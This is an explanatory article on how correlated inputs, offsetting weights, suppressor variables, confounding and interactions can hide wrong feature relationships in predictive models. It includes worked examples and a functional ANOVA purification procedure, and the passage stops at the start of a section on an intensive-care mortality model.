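# Detecting wrong feature relationships in black-box models with correlated inputs

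## What does it mean for a model to learn a wrong relationship?

A predictive model has learned a wrong relationship when its output responds to an input in a way that misrepresents the data it was trained on or misleads the people who rely on it. Such a model can still predict well. For example, a house-price model can come close on almost every sale and yet lower its estimate for each extra bedroom. Statisticians know this problem from regression, where readers can see an odd coefficient and question it, but many machine-learning models have no coefficients to inspect.

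### Models, features and curves

Supervised prediction is the task of guessing an output from inputs after seeing examples of both. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Machine Learning* uses the common example of predicting a house's price from its characteristics. A learning algorithm receives a table in which each row is one case, such as a sold house. One column holds the outcome, and every other column is a feature, a named input variable such as floor area. The algorithm searches a family of functions for one whose outputs are close to the recorded outcomes. Analysts score that function on held-out test data, rows not used in training, because a flexible function can memorise the rows it has seen. A good score means that the function predicts well overall on new cases from the same source, but the score doesn't measure how any single feature contributes to the predictions.

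Two features are correlated when they tend to move together. For example, larger houses tend to have more bedrooms, and older workers tend to have more years of experience. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the two features follow a straight line. Strong correlation causes most of the problems in this subject because it leaves few cases in which one feature changes while the other stays the same.

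Models of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient dies, usually add their terms on the log-odds scale. If p is the probability of the event, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, and −2.2 means about 0.1. Adding 1 to the log odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Going from −3 to −2 raises p from 0.05 to 0.12, while going from 0 to 1 raises it from 0.50 to 0.73.

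In a black-box model, such as a neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees, nobody can tell from the structure how the prediction depends on a given feature. A glass-box model is one that a person can read completely. In *DNAMite*, a paper on predicting patient survival, Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024) count a model as glass-box if a collection of simple plots describes it in full. A linear model qualifies because it can be plotted as one straight line per feature. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), which uses the term "white-box", warns that a transparent model can in practice grow too large for anyone to follow.

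The glass-box model that matters most here is the additive model:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value given the features, and b0 is a constant. Each fj is a shape function, a curve that gives the contribution of feature xj alone. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. When the outcome is a price, g can leave the value unchanged, and when it is a probability, g is usually the log odds. If every fj is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary linear or logistic regression.

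By convention, each curve averages zero over the training data. Van Ness and colleagues explain that the formula needs a rule like this because, without one, we could raise one curve by 1 everywhere and lower another by 1 without changing any prediction. This ambiguity is harmless and the convention removes it, but it is a first example of a more serious problem, which is that a model's predictions need not determine its curves.

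*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted an additive model with a few extra two-feature terms to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict death. Its curve for age, in log-odds, is about −0.27 below age 50 and reaches about +0.35 at age 86. For a patient whose baseline and other contributions add up to −2.2, a risk of 10 percent, being under 50 lowers the risk to about 8 percent and being 86 raises it to about 14 percent. The curve is the model's learned relationship for age, meaning how its prediction changes with age according to the model's own function. A black-box model has learned relationships that are just as definite, but it has no curve that displays them.

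### Three faults

People say "the model learned the wrong thing" of at least three different situations, and the remedies differ.

In the first case, the data do not determine the relationship. Suppose the builders in a town have always put in one bedroom for every 400 square feet, so the sales records contain almost no two houses of equal size with different numbers of bedrooms. An equation that predicts price from floor area alone fits these records. So does one that gives positive weight to both area and bedrooms, and so does one that gives area too much weight and offsets the excess with a negative weight on bedrooms. Training returns one of these equations, and we cannot tell from the records whether it is the right one.

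Leo Breiman (2001) listed "the multiplicity of good models" among the lessons of machine learning and gave it its usual name, the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give four accounts of one killing. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the Rashomon set as the models in a given class that perform about as well as the best ones. Which of these models an analyst gets can depend on arbitrary or random factors in training. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the extent to which the choice of model is left open as a sign of how much these factors shape the result.

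Wrong relationships are harder to identify in data on real houses than in the invented town. O'Reilly's *Regression and Prediction*, a chapter of a data-science textbook, fits a linear equation to sales in King County, in the US state of Washington, and obtains a coefficient of about −51,900 dollars per bedroom. After a refit without floor area, finished basement area and bathrooms, the coefficient becomes +27,151. This change doesn't make the negative coefficient a mistake, because the two coefficients measure different things. In the refitted equation, bedrooms stand in for size. The original equation compares houses of the same size, where an extra bedroom means smaller rooms, which buyers may well dislike. Molnar, in *Business Analytics*, gives the same explanation for a negative weight on rooms, but also offers a second, that the equation becomes unstable when the correlation is too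 strong. The negative sign would be a real finding under the first explanation and an accident of the fit under the second.

Evidence from elsewhere does not settle the matter. *The Value of Housing Characteristics* (Sirmans and Macpherson, 2003), a brief for the US realtors' association, analysed more than 28,800 sales around Philadelphia and found that each extra bedroom added about 4 percent to the price with other features held fixed. Buyers there may want different things, or the two equations may hold different things fixed. The Philadelphia figures also look odd, because a full bathroom adds about 24 percent to the price while 1,000 square feet of living space adds only 3.3 percent. The bathroom figure probably includes some of the effect of size.

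A model can also misfit a relationship that the records do show. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found low risk at body temperatures between 36 and 40 °C, somewhat higher risk below that range and far higher risk above 40.5 °C. A logistic regression with a single weight for temperature can only fit a straight line to this pattern. If the line slopes upward to match the high risk from fever, it gives the coldest patients the lowest risk, which the records contradict. A model that is too flexible makes the opposite error and fits a curve to chance variation in the training rows. A better fit or more data can correct either error. In the invented town, neither would help unless someone found houses that broke the builders' rule.

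The third fault, confounding, is the hardest to see because the relationship is true of the data. An unrecorded variable produced it, and it fails in the model's intended use. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, a scikit-learn tutorial, illustrates this by simulating 10,000 workers. The simulated hourly wage rises by 2 for a college degree, by 5 per unit of ability, and also with experience and a parent's wage. Ability makes a degree more likely. A linear model with all four features recovers the true coefficients and explains 97.5 percent of the variation in test wages. Without ability, which real surveys seldom measure, the model still explains 96.8 percent, but the coefficient for the degree is too high. The simulation's settings imply that graduates have about 0.19 units more ability than non-graduates on average. At 5 per unit, that difference adds nearly 1 to the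 degree's coefficient, raising it from 2 to about 3.

The 3 is accurate as a description, since graduates in the simulation do earn about 3 more than other workers with equal experience and equal parental wages. But it overstates by half what someone deciding whether to take a degree would gain from it. In the best-known real case, models trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of dying of pneumonia for patients with asthma, because those patients had received faster and more intensive care.

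The same stretch of curve can fall under any of these headings, depending on facts that the plot doesn't show. In the pneumonia model, risk appears to drop above age 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, since very few patients were 95 or older and the error bars there leave room for a flat line. In that case the drop is a misfit, or a stretch that thin data leave undetermined. In a footnote they allow that the drop might be real, because people who reach such an age may have unusual genes, and then the model has no fault here. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, wondered whether the same drop arises because patients who pass 100 receive more aggressive care, which would make it confounded.

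### Inconsistent with what?

Analysts usually come upon a suspect relationship because it is inconsistent with something. It helps to say with what.

People most often use domain knowledge to judge that a learned relationship is wrong, as when a physician objects to a model that shows asthma as protective. This check requires only a readable relationship and someone who knows the field. But experts can be wrong, and they may have a different relationship in mind from the one the model estimates. For example, an expert may think of how house prices change with the number of bedrooms overall, while the model estimates the effect of bedrooms at equal floor area.

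A relationship can also be inconsistent with those in other, equally accurate models. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) ranked features by importance in the ten best-performing models for each of 81 datasets. In one representative dataset, the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another, though the two models had nearly identical accuracy. A reader who had seen only one of the ten models would have had no reason to doubt its ranking. Some of the spread may be the explanation method's own error, because the rankings come from post hoc explanations, which are descriptions an analyst produces by querying or approximating a trained model. The rankings also show only how much a feature matters, not whether it pushes the prediction up or down.

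Lastly, a model's behaviour in one region of the data can be inconsistent with its behaviour in another. The age curve that climbs for decades and then turns down is one example, and heart rate in the same pneumonia model is another. Risk was high at very low and very high rates, and the curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The flat stretch came from the way heart rates were recorded. Caruana and colleagues found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently all such rates were considered normal and entered as 0, the same value used for rates that nobody measured. Breaks in a pattern can be genuine, though. In the same data, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

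These checks catch different faults. Good models tend to disagree when the data do not determine the relationship, and a kink where data are thin suggests a misfit. A confounded relationship may cause neither disagreement nor a kink. Every competent model trained on the same records will learn it, so their agreement does not rule out confounding. Someone who knows how the records were produced has to identify the problem.

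### Association, cause and the use of a model

A learned relationship, an association and a causal effect are easy to confuse. A learned relationship is how a model's prediction depends on a feature. An association is how the real outcome differs, on average, between cases in a population that differ in that feature. A causal effect is how the outcome would change if someone changed the feature and left the rest of the situation alone. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* warns researchers against mistaking a learned relationship for an association. The wage simulation shows how an association can be mistaken for a causal effect.

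Association can be measured in more than one way. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* points out that a plot of wages against education shows a marginal dependence, in which every other feature varies along with education. A regression coefficient describes the dependence with the other included features held fixed. The two can differ in sign, so a curve can change when the feature list changes. Caruana and colleagues write that adding or removing features and retraining will change some of the remaining curves in their own plots. They ask readers not to interpret the curves causally, however readable they are.

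The table of records alone cannot show whether an association is causal. Confounders are variables that influence both the feature and the outcome, as ability does in the wage simulation. Researchers deal with them best by assigning the feature at random in an experiment, so that it cannot depend on anything else. Where that is unethical or too expensive, they may look for an instrumental variable, which shifts the feature and affects the outcome only through it. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's paper, loosely compares this problem to the undetermined kind, because many causal models are compatible with one distribution of observed data, just as many functions predict indistinguishably well.

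Many users can ignore wrong relationships because they only need accurate predictions. The O'Reilly chapter calls prediction the primary purpose of regression in data science. An agent who wants asking prices for ordinary houses in the same county, for example, needs only the total to be accurate. If the coefficient for area is too high and the one for bedrooms is too low, the two errors will keep cancelling as long as new houses resemble the old ones. Similarly, the wage model that omits ability predicts wages nearly as well as the one that includes it.

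Unlike the agent, the homeowner who plans to split one large bedroom into two has to trust the model's bedroom term by itself, because she will change the number of bedrooms without changing the floor area. Anyone who intervenes on a feature has to trust that feature's term in the same way, whether they are remodeling a house, treating a patient or getting a degree.

Moving a model to a new setting can cause the same errors even if no one changes a feature. The King County equation is an extreme case. It predicts a price of about −522,000 dollars for an empty 5,000-square-foot lot, because every parcel in its training data had a building on it. Usually the failure is less obvious. Van Ness and colleagues mention that a visit from a priest can be highly correlated with a patient's death. A model could rely on that feature without anyone noticing, and many other hospitals may not record it.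 *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found, in applications from medical imaging to clinical risk prediction, that models with equally strong held-out performance can behave very differently in deployment. So even users who only want to automate a process have reason to care which of the equally accurate models they use.

Auditors also have to care about wrong relationships because they need to know whether the model reached its outputs on acceptable grounds, which accuracy does not measure. Weld and Bansal give the example of a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although its training objective may measure only productivity. They add that after an accident, someone assessing liability will have to understand the particular decision the system made.

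## How can correlated features offset each other inside a model?

Correlated features can offset each other because a model's prediction depends only on the total of their contributions. An error in one feature's contribution can therefore cancel an opposite error in another's, as with floor area and bedrooms in the house-price equations. Two made-up features are enough to work out how large such errors can be and how little they reduce accuracy.

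Let x1 and x2 be standard normal variables, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.99. The outcome is

y = x1 + x2 + noise

where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of both features. A rival model predicts 3x1 − x2, which triples the effect of x1 and has the wrong sign on x2. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, is 1.08, compared with 1.00 for the true function. R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for, falls from 0.80 to 0.78.

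| Model | Mean squared error | R-squared | Prediction at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 | Mean squared error if the correlation vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 (true) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 2x1 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| 3x1 − x2 (rival) | 1.08 | 0.78 | 4 | 9 |
| 3x1 + x2 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2 | 5 |

The model 3x1 + x2 contains only one of the rival model's two mistakes, and it predicts no better than a constant. Adding the second mistake reduces the prediction error from 5.00 to 1.08.

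To see where these numbers come from, suppose a model's weight is off by a on x1 and by b on x2. Its prediction then differs from the true function by a·x1 + b·x2. Because the noise is independent of the features, the mean squared error rises by the variance of that difference, which is

a² + b² + 2rab

where r is the correlation. Moving weight d from x2 to x1 means setting a = d and b = −d, and the cost becomes 2d²(1 − r). The rival has d = 2, so it pays 2 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.08. If both weights were too high by 2, the last term would add to the cost instead of reducing it. The cost would then be 2d²(1 + r), or 15.92, which is 199 times as much.

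The rival's error is small because it equals 2(x1 − x2), and x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of only about 0.14. Only cases in which the two features differ substantially can distinguish the rival from the true function, and this population has very few of them. At the point (1, −1) the true function gives 0 and the rival gives 4, but that point lies 14 standard deviations out along the difference, so no realistic sample would include it. Changing one feature while holding the other fixed moves towards such points. If the model is applied to a population where the features are uncorrelated, the mean squared error from using the rival instead of the true function rises from 0.08 to 8. The rival's total error rises to 9, compared with 3 for a constant guess.

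### Sampling error and the wrong sign

With unlimited data, ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training cases, would return x1 + x2. With a limited sample, noise can tip the choice. The variance of an estimated weight is approximately

(noise variance / number of cases) × 1/(1 − r²)

Statisticians call the last factor the variance inflation factor. At r = 0.99 it is about 50, so an analyst would need about 5,000 cases to estimate each weight as precisely as with 100 cases and uncorrelated features. With 100 cases, the standard deviation of each estimate is about 0.71 instead of 0.10. A true weight of 1 is then 1.4 standard deviations above zero, and its estimate is negative about 8 percent of the time. Since this can happen to either feature, about one sample in six gives one of them the wrong sign.

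The same 100 cases give a precise estimate of the sum of the two weights, with a standard deviation of only about 0.10. ETH Zurich's lecture notes *Variable Selection, Regularization, Ridging and the Lasso* describe this as the general pattern, in which the data determine the joint contribution of two correlated features well but their individual coefficients poorly.

With more than two features, the formula replaces r² with the share of a feature's variance that the others jointly predict. Pairwise correlations can therefore all be weak even when the features are strongly collinear. If one feature is the sum of ten independent features of equal variance, its correlation with each of them is about 0.32, yet together they reproduce it exactly.

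Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn’t a disease that needs curing*, simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases in which two predictors had a correlation of 0.98 and true weights of 0.4 and 1.9. The estimates of the smaller weight often had the wrong sign, but their average was correct, and the confidence intervals were wide enough to contain the true value as often as they should. Vanhove concludes that collinearity is a shortage of information, which regression output accurately reflects, and that problems arise when analysts ignore the intervals.

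This is persuasive for linear regression, but it relies on the intervals, and a neural network or large tree ensemble usually comes with no standard error for a feature's effect. The user gets one draw from a wide spread of possible effects, with no indication of its width.

### Curves that cancel

Additive models and black boxes can fit curves, and curves offset each other in the same way as weights. Take any function g of x1 and add it to the shape function for x1. Then subtract from the shape function for x2 the best prediction of g(x1) from x2, which is the average of g(x1) among cases with the same x2:

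new f1 = f1(x1) + g(x1)

new f2 = f2(x2) − E[g(x1) | x2]

The predictions change only by the part of g(x1) that x2 does not predict. If the original curves were the true ones, the mean squared error rises by the variance of that part.

With g(x1) = 2x1, the best prediction from x2 is 1.98x2, and the result is almost exactly the rival model. With g(x1) = x1² − 1, the best prediction is about 0.98(x2² − 1), and the error rises by 2(1 − r⁴), again about 0.08. A plot of this second model would show a curve for x1 that turns up at both ends and a curve for x2 that turns down at both ends, although both true effects are straight lines. Smooth bends like these are the easiest to offset. A sudden jump at some value of x1 is harder, because cases just above and just below the jump have nearly the same x2.

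This is concurvity, the nonlinear counterpart of collinearity. Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define the perfect form as a constant and a set of functions, one per feature and not all zero, that add up to zero in every case:

c0 + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gp(xp) = 0

Suppose nonzero functions of several features add up to zero on every case in a dataset. An analyst can add any multiple of these functions to a fitted additive model, which changes the model's curves but not its predictions on those cases. If all the functions are straight lines, the features are perfectly collinear.

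Concurvity can occur even when features are uncorrelated. In one example from Siems and colleagues, x1 is a standard normal variable, x2 is its absolute value, and the outcome equals x2. The correlation between x1 and x2 is zero, but a model can predict the outcome from x2, from the absolute value of x1, or from five times one minus four times the other. Siems and colleagues fitted a neural additive model, which has a small network for each feature, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two learned contributions. This had little practical effect in that run, because the contribution of x1 was on the scale of 0.001 and the contribution of x2 was on the scale of 1. They also fitted a time series as the sum of a daily and a weekly cycle. When they gave both cycles many terms, the model fitted well, but rapid wiggles in one cycle cancelled wiggles in the other.

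A very flexible model can produce concurvity that exists only in its training sample. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, consider models that add the output of an image network to a separate term for known covariates, such as a patient's sex. If the network can reproduce some function of the covariates on every training case, training can move any amount of that function from one term to the other without changing the predictions or the training loss. The two estimated effects can therefore keep changing after the loss has settled. In their simulation with artificial images and a network of about 21,000 parameters, ordinary training approached the true image effect only with larger samples.

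### How training settles the choice

Training methods differ in how they choose among models that fit about equally well. Ridge regression minimizes the mean squared error plus a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1) all add up to 2 and predict almost equally well, but their squares add up to 2, 4 and 10, so ridge regression returns weights close to (1, 1). Hastie (2020) presents ridge regression as a remedy for the nearly singular equations that collinearity produces. The course notes *Ridge Regression* prove that it has a unique solution for any positive λ, even when least squares does not.

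A unique solution can still be wrong. Equal weights are correct in the two-feature example only because the true effects are equal. If the true function were 2x1, ridge regression with λ = 0.1 would return about 1.04x1 + 0.86x2. It would assign nearly half the effect to a feature that has none, with a mean squared error of only 1.03.

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 for (1, 1), 2 for (2, 0) and 4 for (3, −1). This discourages opposite signs but treats every split of 2 between two positive weights equally. In one example, least squares gives 3x1 − x2, and a lasso penalty with λ = 0.02 is enough to change the result to 2x1. This removes the wrong sign but also drops x2 from the model, so a reader could conclude that x2 has no effect on the outcome.

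Tree methods choose features one split at a time, each time dividing the cases at a value of whichever feature reduces the error most. Splits on x1 and x2 are nearly equivalent here, so noise determines which one the tree uses, and after a split on x1, a split on x2 reduces the error little further. De Veaux and Ungar (1994), in *Multicollinearity*, report that multivariate adaptive regression splines, which build a function from simple pieces, also have trouble choosing among collinear features.

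Boosting spreads the choice over many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) contrasts two ways of boosting single-split trees. In one, each new tree uses whichever feature helps most at that point, and the analyst averages several models trained on resampled data to reduce the effect of chance in those choices. Explainable boosting machines instead cycle through the features in small steps, so that the order has little influence. In the two-feature example, cycling would at first give x1 and x2 nearly equal effects even if the true function were 2x1, and only very long training would separate them.

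The reason is easiest to see in gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks. It starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the prediction error fastest. With two weights, an error in their sum shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + r, and an error in their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − r. At r = 0.99, the first rate is 199 times the second. By the time training has removed 99 percent of the error in the sum, it has removed only about 2 percent of the error in the difference.

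The result therefore depends heavily on the initial weights. If training started from weights of 2 and −2 and stopped at that stage, the model would be about 2.94x1 − 0.96x2, which is almost exactly the rival. That start is contrived, and practitioners generally use small initial weights, but these favour equal shares, as ridge regression does. If the true function were 2x1, training from zero would stop near 1.01x1 + 0.97x2.

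A neural network has no single weight for x2, so an auditor can't find the wrong sign by inspecting one weight. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by an output weight. Without the nonlinear functions, the effect of x2 in a network with 100 hidden units would be the sum of 100 products, each a unit's weight on x2 times its output weight. That sum could be −1 even if dozens of the products were positive. With a common choice of nonlinear function, many units respond only in some cases, so the effect of x2 also varies from case to case.

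De Veaux and Ungar found that networks predict better than adaptive splines when features are collinear, and they attribute this to the networks' redundant architecture. Better prediction doesn't mean that the networks divide the effect correctly among those features. Siems and colleagues made one feature an exact copy of another and trained neural additive models from 40 random starting points. The models used both features, although the outcome was generated from only one.

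Some redundancy in a network is harmless. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights changes the list of parameters, but the network still gives the same output for every input. Two networks with very different weights may therefore have learned identical relationships, and comparing their weights won't show whether they have. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many of a network's parameters play no part in the computation and may obscure its structure. Moving an effect from x2 to x1, however, changes the output for inputs where the two features don't follow their usual correlation.

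### When a surprising weight is correct

Opposite weights on correlated features can also be exactly right. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors that record brain activity. The first picks up a signal of interest s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

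x1 = s + d

x2 = d

Subtracting x2 from x1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, even though x2 contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

A suppressor's weight can be as large as one likes. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the weights for sensors of any sensitivity, and they imply that if the second sensor recorded the heartbeat at a tenth of its strength, its weight would have to be −10. The weight can also be positive. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight in a two-class problem:

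w2/w1 = −c·s1/s2

Here c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of that noise. If c is negative, the suppressor's weight has the same sign as the informative feature's weight.

Haufe and colleagues constructed a case of this kind with two channels. On its own, the informative channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the uninformative channel had one of 0.04. The best linear classifier raised the correlation to 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They chose the noise to produce these weights, so the example shows that such weights are possible but not how often they occur. They worry that a surgeon could use large weights to locate a brain function and cut the wrong tissue.

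As a remedy, Haufe and colleagues propose interpreting each feature by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. In the heartbeat example, the covariance for x2 is zero, which correctly shows that the second sensor contains no signal. But the method would not reveal the rival model's error. The covariances of x1 and x2 with the output are both 1.99 for the true function, and 2.01 and 1.97 for the rival. The rival has the wrong sign on x2, but the covariance is still positive because x2 tends to be high when the rival's prediction is high.

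Wilming and colleagues explain that suppressors, unlike confounders, influence only the other feature and have no association with the outcome. Using a suppressor is legitimate, but it works only if the noise stays the same. If someone moved the second sensor, the old weight would no longer cancel the heartbeat.

We cannot tell from the weights alone whether a negative sign comes from a suppressor or from an offsetting error. Suppose x1 and x2 are as before, with correlation 0.99, but the outcome is 10(x1 − x2) plus the same noise. The correct weights are now 10 and −10, although each feature alone has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the outcome. The ridge penalty of 0.1 would shrink the weights to about 0.9 and −0.9, and R-squared would fall from 0.67 to 0.12. So a penalty that protects against false differences can also remove a real one. Differences like this matter when the outcome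 depends on change. Haufe and colleagues give the example of brain activity before and after a stimulus, where a classifier may need large weights on both measurements to compute the difference.

A weight's sign can also look wrong because the reader has forgotten what the model holds fixed, as with the bedrooms in King County. In one of Vanhove's examples, older children write better in a foreign language than younger ones, yet the weight for age is negative because the model compares children with the same motivation, vocabulary and exposure to the language.

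## How do interactions hide what a model has learned about one feature?

Two features interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. In the pneumonia data, for instance, cancer raised the risk of death most for the youngest patients, which neither an age curve nor a single weight for cancer can describe. When a model allows interactions, part of what it has learned about a feature may be in terms that also involve other features. A plot of that feature alone is then incomplete and may even have the wrong shape.

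The standard way to take such a model apart is the functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance). For two features it writes the model's function F as

F(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

where f0 is a constant, f1 and f2 are the main effects, and f12 is the interaction. With more features there is a term for every pair, every triple and so on, so a model with 20 features has more than a million terms. A GA2M keeps only the main effects and a limited number of pairs.

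The terms in this formula aren't unique. Because f12 can be any function of the two features, we can add any function of x1 to f1 and subtract it from f12 without changing a single prediction. Testing the predictions therefore can't reveal which version someone has plotted. The offsets between correlated features were different, because replacing x1 + x2 with 3x1 − x2 does change the output for unusual cases.

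*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of x1 + x2 + x1·x2, which appears to have two main effects and an interaction. The same function can be written as (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which appears to have no main effects. Even a change of units can cause such a shift. If a model multiplies temperature by another feature, recording temperature in kelvin instead of Celsius changes the other feature's coefficient.

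Another of their examples is x1 AND x2, which is 1 when two binary features are both 1 and 0 otherwise. We can treat the whole function as an interaction with no main effects, or we can write it as x1 + x2 − (x1 OR x2), with a main effect of 1 for each feature and a negative interaction. A reader of the first version would conclude that neither feature does anything alone, while a reader of the second would conclude that each raises the output by 1.

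### A rule for dividing the effects

The usual remedy requires the interaction to average zero over x2 at every fixed value of x1, and over x1 at every fixed value of x2. Any part of f12 that depends on x1 alone must then move into f1. The main effects must also average zero, which leaves the overall mean in f0. Lengerich and colleagues call what remains in f12 a pure interaction, meaning variation that no function of fewer features can express.

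Their purification algorithm enforces this rule on models made of trees. Such a model divides each feature into a finite number of bins, so a two-feature interaction is a table with a row for each bin of x1 and a column for each bin of x2. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the average of each row, weighting each cell by how common its combination of values is.
2. Subtract that average from the row and add it to the main effect of x1 in that bin.
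3. Do the same for the columns and x2.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then move the averages of the main effects into the constant.

If the model has three-feature terms, the algorithm starts with those and moves their averages into the two-feature terms. The predictions never change, because the algorithm adds to one term whatever it subtracts from another.

Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. In the table for x1 AND x2, the row for x1 = 1 contains 0 and 1. Subtracting its average of 0.5 leaves −0.5 and 0.5. The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting these averages leaves the pure interaction, which is 0.25 where the features agree and −0.25 where they differ. Each feature's main effect raises the output by 0.5 when the feature goes from 0 to 1. The pure interaction has a variance of 0.0625, one third of the function's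 total variance. Purifying x1 OR x2 gives the same main effects and the same interaction with its signs reversed.

### How correlation changes the division

Now suppose the two features agree 90 percent of the time, which gives them a correlation of 0.8. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for this case in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. For two binary features, the size of the pure interaction in each cell is inversely proportional to the cell's probability. Its sign is positive where the features agree and negative where they differ, or the reverse. The overall scale follows from F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0). The constant and the main effects cancel out of that sum, so its value, which is 1 for AND, comes entirely from the interaction.

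| x1 | x2 | x1 AND x2 | Pure interaction if independent | Probability if correlated | Pure interaction if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The variance of the interaction is now 0.0225, or 9 percent of the total. An additive model would lose little accuracy by leaving it out, because its predictions would be off by only 0.05 in 90 percent of cases. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, where only one of the features is present, it would predict 0.45 instead of 0.

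For binary features that are each 1 half the time, the variance of this interaction is 0.0625(1 − r²), where r is their correlation. The factor 1 − r² is the inverse of the variance inflation factor, so as the correlation grows, interactions become harder to detect at the same rate as separate weights become harder to estimate. Measuring the interaction with the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many cases at a correlation of 0.8 as with independent features, and about 50 times as many at 0.99.

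Purification also takes more passes when features are strongly correlated. Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass over rows and columns is enough when all cells have equal weight. For other weights, they state that each iteration at least halves the remaining row and column averages, but the correlated table is a counterexample. Each full pass leaves those averages at 64 percent of their previous size, which is r², and at a correlation of 0.99 a pass would remove only about 2 percent. In their experiments, the first iteration moved nearly everything, but they used equal or randomly drawn weights, which are unlikely to resemble those of two strongly correlated features. An analyst with such features should check that the averages have reached zero.

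In this example the main effects are 0.5 under both distributions, but in general they change too. If the features are independent, the main effect of x1 in x1 AND x2 is 0.9 when x2 is 1 in 90 percent of cases and 0.1 when x2 is 1 in 10 percent of cases. Two hospitals could therefore purify the same model with their own patients' records and get very different but correct curves for the same feature, so a purified curve can be interpreted only with the distribution used to compute it.

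With independent features, an analyst can find the main effect of x1 by averaging the output at each value of x1. This fails for correlated features. In the table above, the main effect of x1 is only 0.5, but the average output is 0 when x1 = 0 and 0.9 when x1 = 1. The gap is larger than the main effect because cases with x1 = 1 usually have x2 = 1 too. Giles Hooker (2007) dealt with dependent features by defining all the terms jointly. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features, so f12 is uncorrelated with f1 and f2, but f1 and f2 may be correlated with each other.

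According to Rahman's *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014), Hooker proved that this decomposition exists and is unique under a mild restriction on the distribution. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) extended the result, also under conditions on how the features vary together. Real tabular data often violate such conditions because many combinations of values never occur. As Ferrere and colleagues point out, if two binary features are always equal, a model can assign the whole effect to either one, and no rule about averages determines which one.

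They also decomposed a mushroom classifier with 22 features, which allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, of which the data contain 8,124. Main effects alone reproduced its output almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the function is simple on the recorded mushrooms, but it may not be simple on the other combinations. For a network that classified poker hands, main effects accounted for only 0.3 percent of the variation in the output, presumably because the value of a hand depends on how its cards combine. Plots of single features would show almost nothing about that network. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the explicit approach beyond categories by constructing a set of functions adapted to the data distribution.

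Purification can't correct two main effects that offset each other. The rival model 3x1 − x2 has no interaction to purify, so the algorithm would return it unchanged, with the wrong sign on x2.

### Blood urea nitrogen and other fitted models

Lengerich and colleagues tested how much purification matters in practice using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. They trained two kinds of tree-based model to predict death during the hospital stay. The first, a GA2M, fits the main effects first to leave little for the interactions to fit. The second, a set of boosted trees with two levels of splits each, does not fit the main effects first.

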